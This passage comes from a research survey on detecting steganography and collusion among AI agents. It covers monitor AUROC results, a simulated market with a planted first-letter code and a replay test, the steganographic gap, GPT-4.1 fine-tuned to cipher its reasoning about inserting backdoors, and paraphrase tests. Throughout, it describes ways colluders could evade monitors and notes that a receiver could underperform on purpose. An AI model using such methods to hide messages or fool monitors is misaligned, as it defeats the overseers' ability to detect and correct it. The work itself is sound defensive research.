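In a larger experiment, six models hid messages under eight rules, and each model rated how suspicious its own answers were. In 8 of the 48 combinations of model and rule, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means the model tended to rate its stegotexts as less suspicious than its ordinary answers.

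| Writer and monitor | Where the message was | Answers with the full message, out of 400 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | First letters of sentences | 223 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | First letters of every other sentence | 263 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Choices between similar words | 395 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | First letters of sentences | 216 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | First letters of every other sentence | 18 | 0.25 |
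| GPT-5.4-mini | Choices between similar words | 226 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | First letters of every other sentence | 351 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Choices between similar words | 400 | 0.28 |

A low AUROC does not always mean the writer succeeded. GPT's answers under the every-other-sentence rule seemed innocent, but only 18 of 400 contained the full message. Gemini's results for the same rule are more worrying, because 351 of its answers contained it. Choices between similar words were also hard to notice, but carried only 4 bits per answer.

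Ratings with an AUROC well below 0.5 are still informative, since an overseer could in principle flag the answers with the lowest ratings, but the overseer would have to know in advance that the ratings were reversed. Differences between the requests may also explain part of the effect. Tailor and colleagues did not match the ordinary answers in this experiment to the same requests, and a strange request can produce a strange but innocent answer.

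### Does detection keep pace?

All eight of those combinations involved the three commercial models, and none involved the three small open models (two versions of Llama and one of Qwen). But the small models often failed to hide a message at all, and most of the phrases that the Llama models recovered appeared openly in the text. The difference between the two groups therefore may not mean that writers gain more than monitors as models improve.

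There is also a problem with the design, which the GPT-4 result shares. When each model faces a monitor of equal capability, the writer and the monitor improve together. Let E(w, m) be the share of writer w's stegotexts that monitor m misses. The change from a weak pair to a strong pair has two parts:

E(strong, strong) − E(weak, weak) = [E(strong, weak) − E(weak, weak)] + [E(strong, strong) − E(strong, weak)].

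The first bracket is the effect of a better writer, and the second is the effect of a better monitor. To measure them separately, researchers would need results for combinations of weak and strong writers and monitors. The invented numbers below illustrate why.

| Share of stegotexts missed | Weak monitor | Strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak writer | 40% | 10% |
| Strong writer | 80% | 40% |

The strong writer gets past the weak monitor twice as often as the weak writer does. Researchers who tested each writer only against a monitor of equal strength would find 40% both times and might conclude that nothing had changed. The strong writer's advantage would matter to a company that uses an older, more trusted model to monitor its newest one. An auditor who uses the newest model to check the output of older ones would be in a much better position.

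The experiments so far cover only parts of this grid. Motwani and colleagues tested models against equally capable overseers, and in Tailor and colleagues' larger experiment each model monitored itself. Karpov kept the monitor fixed, which is better for comparing encoding models, but he reports its detection results on the number sequences for only three leading models. Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4 at encoding, and no corresponding series tests older and newer monitors on the same texts. Better monitors may well catch more, as Anwar and colleagues found with codewords, but that does not show whether they keep up with better encoding models.

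To fill the grid, researchers could use several generations from one model family and show every monitor the same texts. A program should confirm that each stegotext contains its message, so that failed encodings don't count as successful evasion. The researchers would also need ordinary answers from each encoding model to the same requests, and should count refusals separately. With 400 stegotexts from each encoding model, they could measure a detection rate to within about 5 percentage points. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 ordinary answers without any false alarms.

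Such a study would also need newer models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest encoding models in these experiments, but neither is among the strongest models available in October 2026.

Even a complete grid would describe only models that encode messages using their own language ability. Tailor and colleagues note that Rippin and colleagues (2026) showed how access to tools can help agents carry out more sophisticated schemes. A stronger monitor would not help against a perfectly secure scheme.

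## A simulated market where monitors read every message

In October 2026 Denamganaï tried his replay test alongside message-reading monitors in a simulated market. He supplied the hidden code himself, so he knew which markets contained it.

### Three sellers and three buyers

The market is a double auction, in which sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Each market has three sellers and three buyers and lasts ten simulated hours. A lot is worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so sellers earn more if they don't undercut one another. Each seller may send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. All six agents run on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

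Two of the sellers are the speaker and its partner. The speaker's messages come from a script instead of its model. In the basic version, the script picks one of eight short remarks about the market. Each remark has two wordings with the same meaning, one beginning with S and the other with L, and a balanced random schedule decides which is sent. In markets with the code, the partner has private instructions that S means "hold your ask" and L means "lower it".

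There were five conditions, with ten markets in each:

- no collusion;
- a bonus that depends on the pair's combined profit, with neutral messages;
- the same bonus, with the speaker stating its intention openly ("Sticking with my ask this hour");
- the bonus and the hidden code;
- the code and a stated intention, which agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others.

### What the monitors answered

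Denamganaï gave the monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, the messages from one market, asked whether the market contained collusion, and took the majority of five answers. One version of the monitor read only the speaker's messages, and another read every seller's messages.

The monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. It raised no false alarms but missed all 40 markets in which the pair colluded in some way. In the markets with the code and neutral remarks, no one reading only the speaker's messages could have done better, because the same script wrote those messages with and without the code. Where the speaker announced its intention, the messages contained a clue, but one seller's remark about its own price doesn't look like coordination.

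The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 35 of the 40 markets with collusion (a detection rate of 88%) and 9 of the 10 without (a false-positive rate of 90%), which is slightly worse than guessing. It flagged 6 of the 10 markets with the code and no stated intention, fewer than among the markets without collusion, and it never named the colluding pair. Ten markets without collusion are too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely, but even the lowest plausible value is about 55%.

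These false alarms are more reasonable than their number suggests. The other sellers' models wrote their own messages and openly discussed price floors, which a competition lawyer might well call collusion. In this experiment, "no collusion" means only that nobody had told the sellers to collude. Still, an overseer would have learned nothing about the hidden code from either monitor.

### Rewording a message and replaying it

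Denamganaï calls his replay test Partner-Outsider Positive Listening. ("Positive listening" is an older term for a change in one agent's behaviour caused by another agent's message.) It relies on the fact that a rewording with the same meaning should matter only to someone who was reading the wording. The test has six steps:

1. Choose an hour in which the partner received a message from the speaker, and take the partner's prompt from the log.
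2. Have another model reword the message and keep its meaning.
3. Replay the prompt five times with the original message and five times with the reworded one.
4. Sort the partner's replies by whether it lowered, held, raised or withdrew its ask, and measure how far the two sets of replies differ.
5. Replay the original message five more times, measure how far two sets of replies to the same message differ, and subtract this "noise floor".
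6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with an outsider, and subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. Leaving out the notes was essential because they mentioned the code in all 40 hours sampled from the first set of code markets.

The measure in steps 4 and 5 is the total variation distance. If p(a) is the share of replies with action a after the original message, and q(a) is the share after the reworded one, the distance is

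TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum runs over the four actions. It is 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when they have no action in common.

Suppose the partner holds its ask in 80% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 20%. After the rewording, it holds its ask in 30% of replies and lowers it in 70%. The distance is ½ (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50. If the outsider's replies shift by 0.05, and both figures already exclude the noise floor, the score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

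Correcting for the noise floor is necessary because five replies are a small sample. A seller that ignored every message and held or lowered its ask at random would still show an average distance of about 0.25 between two sets of five replies. Without the correction, such a seller could be mistaken for a colluding one.

The test also includes an outsider because a clumsy rewording may change a message's meaning, and any attentive seller might then act differently. Comparing the partner with the outsider removes this effect if both respond to the new meaning in the same way. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap instead compares what an informed and an uninformed model can each do with the text on a test task.

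### A clear difference between code and no code

Each score in the table is an average over 40 hours drawn from ten markets. The last two rows come from the same ten markets.

| Market | Score | 95% interval | Flagged from speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | −0.086 to 0.042 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | −0.126 to 0.095 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
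| Joint bonus, stated intention | −0.100 | −0.224 to 0.000 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.590 | 0.411 to 0.748 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.480 | 0.317 to 0.640 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention contradicts | 0.525 | 0.298 to 0.737 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Every interval with the code lies well above zero, while those without it all include or end at zero. In a first analysis of the code markets, the partner's distance was 0.615 and the outsider's was 0.000, so the whole difference came from the partner.

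The score did not reach 1, although the partner followed the code in 35 of 36 hours in a preliminary check. One likely reason is that a reworded message usually begins with neither S nor L. The partner then has no instruction, but may still happen to do what the original message instructed. The score therefore does not reliably measure how often a partner follows a code.

An outsider that ignored all messages would also produce a high score with the code and a score near zero without it. To check for this, Denamganaï replaced the speaker's message with others the script could have chosen, changing both meaning and wording. When the speaker stated its intention openly, the outsider's replies shifted by 0.052 (interval 0.003 to 0.104), which suggests that it paid a little attention to the messages.

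The outsider also raised its ask in 89% of its replies to the original messages, which left little room for its replies to vary with the message. Denamganaï therefore ran a second analysis that compared each reply with the same seller's usual ask. The score was 0.635 for the code alone and between −0.050 and 0.053 in the three conditions without a code, so the result does not seem to depend on the outsider's habit of pricing high.

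These scores can't be compared directly with the monitors' counts, because the monitors judged one market at a time, while each score combines hours from ten markets under the same condition. An overseer judging a single market would have at most nine usable hours, and the experiment gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for that case.

Denamganaï also knew which pair to test. Three sellers form six pairs of speaker and listener, while 50 agents form 2,450. Testing one pair over 40 sampled hours, with 30 replies per hour, takes 1,200 replies. An overseer of a large group would need some other reason to suspect a few pairs first, and would have to allow for false alarms when testing many pairs.

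### What the replay would miss

The evidence comes from one author, one market design and one model. The speaker was a script, so the experiment shows only that the test can detect a partner following a code it was given, not that two models would invent a code, agree on it or keep it secret. The code was also easy to detect because the rewording changed the first letter in 236 of 240 messages. A code that survived rewording better would produce a lower score.

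The colluders did not know about the test or adapt to it. Denamganaï acknowledges that agents who expected someone to edit their messages could defeat the test by authenticating them. The overseer edits only the latest message, so the test would miss a convention that depends on earlier messages.

The test also misses codes carried by meaning, since a faithful rewording preserves them. The score would also be near zero if the outsider knew the code. The test could therefore miss a convention that two copies of a model share because of their training, without any private instruction, when the outsider is a third copy.

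A high score does not prove wrongdoing either, because two agents from the same company might use harmless abbreviations that an outsider does not understand. A pair can also collude without a private channel and score close to zero, as happened in the markets with a joint bonus and neutral messages. The test detects that one agent acts on wording that means nothing to the outsider, and the overseer has to find out why.

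### Model judges in other group tasks

Other experiments suggest that reading the messages is not enough to detect collusion. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, had agents play blackjack and share information about the cards through public signals. Even strong Claude models could not tell colluding games from honest ones without seeing a few examples of that type of signalling. When Claude Sonnet was instead given examples of collusion in a committee discussion, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

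They also looked at settings that other researchers had built, in which agents came to collude without instructions. In one of these, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A judge that waits for agents to describe their plan would have missed nearly all of them. (Rose and colleagues' own detector reads the models' activations, which a later section discusses.)

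Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, estimated how much collusion a reader of the public discussion could detect at best. Committees of three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted between two options. Some committees included a hidden group instructed to push the worse option. In 57% of these collusion attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. They built a detector that knew every agent's public position in every round, and it caught 5% of the attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

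A weak detector can look excellent if it is tested late. A simple rule that checked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, when the overseer could no longer prevent the decision, but it could find nothing before the vote. The replay test could in principle run earlier, because it needs only the prompt an agent is about to answer, although Denamganaï ran it on finished markets.

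Mohsin and Rahman also included agents that were told to collude and refused. The double auction has no such agents, and adding them would be useful. A partner that knows the code but ignores it should score near zero, which would confirm that the test detects use of a code rather than mere knowledge of it.

### Judging agents by what they gain

An overseer can also ignore the messages and look at who benefits. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. They measured each agent's regret, the reward it lost by not choosing its best action given what everyone else did. If a pair of agents has an average regret of 1 and the others average 3, the pair has an advantage of 2.

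The researchers gave two agents a channel that the rest of the group could not read, and compared this group with one that had only public messages. They tested 19 models, and GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Instruction to the pair | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the shared task | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
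| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence of hidden collusion, in which the actions favour the pair but the conversation looks innocent. This evidence is weak, because if the private channel made no difference, the pair would have an advantage in about half of the models by chance, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The effect of the explicit instruction is much more convincing, because 15 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

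An advantage can also have an innocent cause. In one private conversation, an agent claims a poster-making job that suits its skills and suggests to the other agent that they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of giving two agents more opportunity to talk.

The judge and the regret measure often gave different results. Across the 19 models, pairs that gained more did not tend to show a larger rise in the collusion score, even when they had instructions to favour themselves. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose cooperative actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An overseer who relied on the judge alone would flag these pairs and miss others that gained without saying anything suspicious.

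Regret is useful only when the overseer knows what the group should be maximising and can calculate how well each agent could have done. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the overseer knows which agents belong to the suspected group. When these conditions hold, the method could detect damage from a code carried by the meaning of messages, or from collusion without messages, neither of which the replay test can detect.

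### Removing the signal altogether

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) used an intervention like Denamganaï's, but their bidders passed each other internal numerical states instead of text. For each suspect state, the researchers compared the receiver's probabilities for different bids with those it gave when they blocked the state or replaced it with a neutral one. A shift towards low bids, or any large change in the probabilities, raised the score.

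This comparison alone averaged an AUROC of 0.814 across four models, from 0.735 for two of them to 0.994 for Mistral 7B. The figure covers open collusion in text as well as the hidden signal. The researchers had designed the signal to encourage low bids and told the receiver to expect a private signal.

Removing a signal changes both its form and its meaning, so the method's result can depend on content that a careful paraphrase would preserve. But the method doesn't show whether an outsider would have reacted the same way. It also requires access to the models' internals, so an overseer who sees only messages and bids could not use it.

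### Mutual information and shuffled records

Some detectors look for a statistical link between what one agent writes and what happens afterwards. Mutual information measures the strength of such a link in bits and is zero when the two are unrelated. For the first-letter code, suppose that S and L are equally common, the partner either holds or lowers its ask, and it obeys both letters equally often. If it obeys a share f of the time, the mutual information per hour is

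I = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

When the partner follows the letter 97% of the time, as in Denamganaï's preliminary check, the statistical link between the letter and the partner's action is about 0.82 bits. In the markets where the speaker also stated an intention, the partner followed the letter in only 59 of 90 hours (66%), which reduces the link to about 0.07 bits. A partner that obeys two times out of three is still useful to the speaker, even though the link is much weaker.

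A permutation test checks whether such a link could be due to chance. The overseer repeatedly shuffles the record, for example by pairing each message with the action from a random hour. For the 90 hours above, shuffling would give about 45 matches on average, and 59 or more in roughly one shuffle out of 500. As with decoding, the result is convincing only if the overseer chose the feature beforehand. If the overseer tested 100 unrelated features, at least one would show a link this strong by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

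A real link may also be innocent, because sellers respond to what their competitors say and two sellers may react to the same change in price. If a supplier with low costs wins most auctions, shuffling the suppliers' names will reveal an imbalance even though nobody has colluded. Denamganaï's outsider is one way to deal with this, since it is given the same public information as the partner. Mutual information can, however, detect codes carried by meaning if the overseer measures the right feature of the messages.

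*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, submitted August 2026) proposes combining these two methods with statistics on wording, timing and tool use. The framework is for overseers who can't inspect other companies' models. It would set its alarm threshold using groups known to be honest, and test the detector against colluders who keep changing their code to avoid it.

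Ghanem states that all the results in the paper's tables are placeholders. They include an AUROC of 0.99 for the combined detector against known codes and 0.56 against colluders who had adapted eight times and could use tools freely. These numbers are what Ghanem expects to find, not evidence of how well the detector works.

The same applies to the 0.82 that Ghanem lists for a detector using mutual information alone. The planned comparison would use a reproduction of *Audit the Whisper*, a 2025 framework by Tailor, but the 0.82 did not come from that framework. *Audit the Whisper* combines several statistical tests over repeated runs, and Ghanem describes it as limited to a fixed family of codes and to agents without tools.

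Ghanem's mathematical argument does not depend on the placeholders. It extends the limit on text-only tests to an overseer who sees only some of the messages. If the messages contribute independently to the divergence D and the overseer sees a random share r of them, the advantage over guessing is at most √(rD/2). Seeing only a quarter of the messages halves this bound. Colluders could also spread a message over several sessions, so that an overseer who analyses each session separately never has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

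## Comparing what two models can do with the same text

A hidden message is worth sending only if the receiver can use it, so Anwar and colleagues measure how much a text helps two different models with a task. One is the receiver, which may know a hidden code. The other, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is how much more the text helps the receiver than the sentinel. A positive gap means the text holds information that only the receiver can use.

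This method needs no sample of innocent text, which is hard to collect for a model's reasoning. The overseer only needs to run a model that lacks the code and measure how well it does with the text. The method can also detect codes carried by the text's meaning, which Denamganaï's replay test would miss.

### Usable information and the gap

The overseer first chooses an auditing task, which is a set of questions with known answers. Each model answers the questions with and without the text. Let U(X) be a model's success rate when it sees only the question X, and U(X, Z) its success rate when it also sees the text Z. The usable information in the text is the improvement:

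I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

Usable information depends on the reader. An encrypted page contains as much information as the original in the usual mathematical sense, but a model without the key cannot use it. In the formal definition, each U is the best success rate a model of the given kind could achieve. A model can always ignore a text that confuses it, so the usable information counts as zero if the text lowers a model's score.

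The gap and its normalised form are

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel),

Δ / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver).

For example:

| Model | Without the text | With the text | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75, which means the sentinel can't use three quarters of what the receiver gains from the text.

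The normalised gap makes different tasks easier to compare, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. A receiver that gains 4 points and a sentinel that gains 1 also have a normalised gap of 0.75, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Even the 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points if the overseer used 100 questions and all the answers were independent. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 6 points. The result is also an average over a batch of texts, so it doesn't identify which of them carried a message.

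### Perfectly hidden messages

The same formulas apply when the auditing task is to decide whether a text contains a message at all. Suppose half the texts are stegotexts, and the receiver always recognises its own code. Its success rate rises from 50% to 100%. The best possible sentinel reaches (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between stegotexts and cover texts. The receiver gains 1/2 and the sentinel gains TV/2, so the normalised gap is

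1 − TV.

The normalised gap grows as the hiding improves, and reaches its maximum of 1 for a perfectly secure scheme, where TV is zero. With a divergence of 0.02 nats per text, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.10, so the normalised gap is at least 0.90. This calculation connects the new measure to the older theory but doesn't provide a practical detector, because the overseer would need texts that were already labelled.

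### Ciphering the reasoning by degrees

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the gap behaves as it should in a case where they controlled how much the sentinel could read. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote step-by-step reasoning for school maths problems, harder multiple-choice questions and coin-flip puzzles. In each puzzle, a coin starts on one side, and the model has to track it through flips described only as "same side" or "different side".

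The researchers then applied a simple letter-substitution cipher to a random share of the words. The sentinel, a copy of the same model, saw the partly ciphered reasoning. The receiver always saw the original, so it stood in for a model that reads the cipher perfectly. Both had to answer at once, without further reasoning. Their success rates give these normalised gaps:

| Share of words ciphered | Coin flips | School maths | Multiple choice |
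|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap grew smoothly with the amount of ciphering. A reader could spot a page of scrambled words without this method, so the experiment tests the measure but gives little evidence about catching a careful sender. Text that looked heavily disguised could still be useful to the sentinel, which kept about 80% of the benefit on coin flips when half the words were ciphered.

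### Models trained to use codewords

The coin-flip codewords mentioned earlier came from a more realistic experiment, in which the researchers trained three versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first reasoned normally, the second used the "Sun" and "Moon" code, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The prompts for the two coded versions explained the codewords, and training penalised the words "heads" and "tails". The four-word version needed an extra reward for variety, because without it the model settled on one word for each side.

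| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |

When the receiver and sentinel were the same version, the gap was about zero. The sentinel lacked two codewords in each of the last two rows, yet the gaps are very different. The likely reason is that a sentinel can infer a codeword it lacks from one it knows. In one example of the reasoning, "Moon" precedes a flip that lands on the "same side", and the model then writes "West". A sentinel that knows "Moon" can infer what "West" means, but one that knows no codewords can't make this inference. The number of codewords a sentinel lacks is therefore a poor guide to how much it can read.

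### Giving the sentinel more time

The sentinels in that experiment had to answer immediately, so they had no chance to work out the code. Anwar and colleagues also gave the reasoning that used "Sun" and "Moon" to two ordinary Qwen models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. They made the models think for longer by adding "Wait" to their reasoning until it reached a set length. The gap shrank as that length increased.

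A sentinel with time to think might solve the puzzles itself, since they had at most eight coin flips. The researchers told it not to in the prompt, and they also checked how often its reasoning explicitly matched "Sun" to heads and "Moon" to tails. The sentinel made this match more often when it had longer to think, which suggests that it was decoding the words.

A gap of 0.92 therefore describes a sentinel with limited time to think. An overseer who plans to let a monitor think for several minutes should measure the gap with that much thinking time. If the gap disappears, the code only slows the monitor down.

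The researchers also trained a model to reword the coded reasoning so that the sentinel could use it. They rewarded the model when the sentinel gained as much from the reworded text as the receiver did, and penalised it when the receiver's answers got worse. The sentinel's gain rose from 3.5 to 48 points while the receiver's stayed at 51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. Another rewording model, trained only to preserve the receiver's answers, left the gap at 0.91.

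### GPT-4.1 and a concealed secret

In the most elaborate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that looks like gibberish. The model had to solve programming problems and insert a backdoor, a flaw that makes the program misbehave on one secret input. The auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. The researchers excluded any reasoning that contained the input word for word.

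The table gives each model's usable information in percentage points, followed by the normalised gaps.

| Training examples | Receiver | GPT-4.1 as sentinel | GPT-5 as sentinel | Gap with GPT-4.1 | Gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 32.5 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 42.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 44.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 30.3 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
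| 6,000 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gap increases as the receiver gets better at hiding its reasoning. The last row doesn't support this. The receiver recovered only 23.5% of the secrets, so the gap with GPT-5 shrank from 56 to 23.5 points even as the normalised gap reached its maximum. All the success rates in that row could have come from as few as 17 pieces of reasoning, each tested five times. With 17, the receiver's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

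GPT-4.1 recovered far more secrets than the newer GPT-5, possibly because GPT-4.1 belongs to the same family as the receiver and may handle the cipher in a similar way. But GPT-5 also often returned an empty answer when given ciphered text. The researchers suspect that its safety training discourages it from processing such material. Empty answers count as failures to find the secret, so they account for part of the large gap. Testing an older model from another company, or scoring empty answers separately, would help distinguish the two explanations.

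GPT-4.1's success may not involve much decoding either. The cipher left numbers unchanged, and the secrets consisted largely of numbers, such as a short list of integers. A sentinel could perhaps reconstruct a secret from the digits without decoding the surrounding words.

### Signals that anyone can read

A model can also encode information without making it secret. In an experiment based on earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan using only its summary. In the data, English applicants were always unsuccessful and Welsh applicants always successful. The researchers rewarded summaries that were negative about English applicants and positive about Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model's decisions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses.

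The sentinel was the original model before this training. With the summary, both models predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time. The receiver gained 11 points from the summary. The sentinel gained about twice as many because it started lower, so the normalised gap was −1.00. Any capable reader could recognise the tone, and the method correctly found nothing that only the receiver could use.

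The summaries are harmful even without a gap, because they still steer decisions by nationality. An overseer could also miss this steering by asking the wrong question. When the auditing task was to name the applicant's nationality, the two models scored 44% and 46%, and neither gained anything from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model trained for longer switched from a public signal to a private one, which produced a positive gap. Anwar and colleagues couldn't train theirs that long because the training became unstable.

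They did find positive gaps in a related test with six private signals. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen model to mark nationality in its summaries through one of these:

- the style of the headings;
- the type of list;
- a choice between two words;
- the grammatical voice;
- the topics covered;
- a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts.

The receiver always made the right decision. A sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right in 48% to 74% of cases, which gave gaps of 27 to 52 points.

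Four of the gaps were between 27 and 34 points, about what one would expect when the receiver is always right and the applicant's finances alone allow a success rate of about 70%. The gap for heading style was 52 points, partly because the sentinel did worse on summaries in an unfamiliar style. Having the sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style raised its success rate from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. Rewriting didn't help with the topics signal, whose gap was 48 points. Those summaries contained invented concerns, such as a missing credit history, which misled the sentinel but which the receiver had learned to ignore.

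### When the sentinel is too weak or too strong

The loan result shows how much the gap depends on where each model starts. In the ciphering experiment, the researchers also tried the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the sentinel for the larger one. On school maths with no ciphering, the readable reasoning raised the receiver's success rate from 32% to 91% and the weaker sentinel's from 15% to 93%. The receiver gained 59 points and the sentinel 78, so the gap was −19 points.

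A negative gap can mask a hidden message. With this weak sentinel, the gap stayed below zero until the cipher affected more than a quarter of the words, so an overseer who looked only for positive gaps would have missed all ciphering below that level.

A weak sentinel can cause false alarms too. Suppose a text gives a noisy clue to a yes-or-no question. A receiver that interprets the clue sensibly might be right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always answers yes is right 50%. The gap is 19 points even though the text hides no message.

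Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels of different abilities, because a gap that persists with capable sentinels is better evidence of a code. This works only if even a capable sentinel needs the text to do the task. A sentinel that solves 95% of the problems on its own can gain almost nothing from reading a solution. If the same readable text raises the receiver from 50% to 90%, the normalised gap will be close to 1 even though the text contains no code. Recovering a secret is a safer auditing task than solving a maths problem, because no sentinel can do it well without the text.

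### Choosing the task and the setting

The choice of auditing task can reverse the result. The researchers added a sentence showing that the model knew it was being evaluated to about half of the multiple-choice reasoning, then ciphered every word but left the digits readable. When asked to answer the original question, the receiver gained 26.6 points and the sentinel 24.1, because the digits were enough to find most answers. An overseer who used only this task would have concluded that the text contained almost no hidden information. When asked to spot the added sentence, however, the receiver gained 37.1 points and the sentinel gained none.

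Testing more tasks helps because each one can reduce the sender's options, but for any finite list, a sender can in theory hide a message that is useless for every task on it and useful for something else. The overseer also needs the right answers, which is easy for maths and harder when nobody knows what a model might be hiding. The method is most sensitive to messages that affect decisions. A single hidden bit can create a gap between the two models' performance if it decides a yes-or-no question, while a long watermark that affects no decision creates none.

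The test must also include whatever the receiver will see in real use. Suppose the right answer Y is 0 or 1, and let W be 1 if the date is odd and 0 if it is even. The sender hides

S = 0 if Y = W, and S = 1 if Y ≠ W.

If the overseer leaves the date out of the test, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the answer is, so decoding S doesn't help the receiver and the gap is zero. In real use, the receiver knows the date and always gets the answer right, so a sentinel that reaches 60% would leave a gap of 40 points.

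This method works well on a written chain of reasoning, because the text is easy to replay and the answers are safe to score. An agent that browses the web or uses other companies' services is much harder to test, because the overseer may be unable to recreate what the agent saw. In either case, the test would miss delayed effects.

The receiver could also answer badly on purpose. In the worked example, it would close the gap by scoring 60% instead of 90%. Dropping to 50% would look suspicious, because the receiver would seem to get no benefit from its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues argue that the receiver would therefore have to estimate how well the sentinel does, and that an overseer can make this difficult by keeping the sentinel's identity secret. The argument is plausible, but none of their experiments includes a receiver that tries to cheat.

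### From planted codes to ordinary models

Because current models had shown only limited ability to hide their reasoning, the researchers induced every encoding themselves by ciphering text, rewarding particular words or a particular tone, or fine-tuning on coded examples. The gap usually responded as it should when the experimenter knew what was hidden, but the experiments didn't measure how often two ordinary models would produce a large gap with nothing hidden. The summaries with unusual headings suggest that this could happen, since unfamiliar style alone seems to have added about 17 points.

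An experiment by Tailor and colleagues on unmodified models can be interpreted in the same way. Gemini could read nearly all the phrases hidden in word lengths, while GPT and Claude could read very few. If none of them could have guessed the phrases without the text, the normalised gap is 0.88 with GPT as the sentinel and 0.99 with Claude. But all three models knew the encoding rule, so these gaps reflect a difference in skill rather than a shared secret. The researchers had also asked the models to hide the phrases.

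The strange reasoning from OpenAI's o3 would be a more natural test, because nobody asked the model to write that way. An overseer would need o3's full reasoning and a way to feed it back to both o3 and a sentinel. Anthropic instead used a paraphrase test to check Claude Opus 4.6 for encoded reasoning, a test that Anwar and colleagues consider unreliable. Before anyone treats a gap in such a model as evidence of a code, it would help to measure the gaps between many pairs of ordinary models on reasoning that all of them can read.

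## Paraphrasing reasoning to test it for hidden content

In the paraphrase test, an overseer rewords a model's reasoning, keeping the meaning, and checks whether the new version is as useful as the old one. If it is less useful, some of the value may have been in the wording. For example, a model might use a numbered list to record a 1 and a bulleted list to record a 0, then rely on that digit a few lines later. A paraphrase that picks the list style at random would erase the digit.

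Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a model a paraphrase of its own reasoning before it answered, and found little sign that its accuracy depended on the original wording. Their models had not been through the long reinforcement learning that today's reasoning models get, during which researchers expect a hidden code to develop.

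### Retraining on reworded reasoning

An overseer could paraphrase each paragraph as soon as the model writes it, so that the model never sees its own wording. However, the unfamiliar text may distract the model. When Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this in 2025, asking the model to write its thoughts in separate blocks cut its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems (MATH) by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

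Roger therefore moved the rewording into training. The procedure in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* has four steps:

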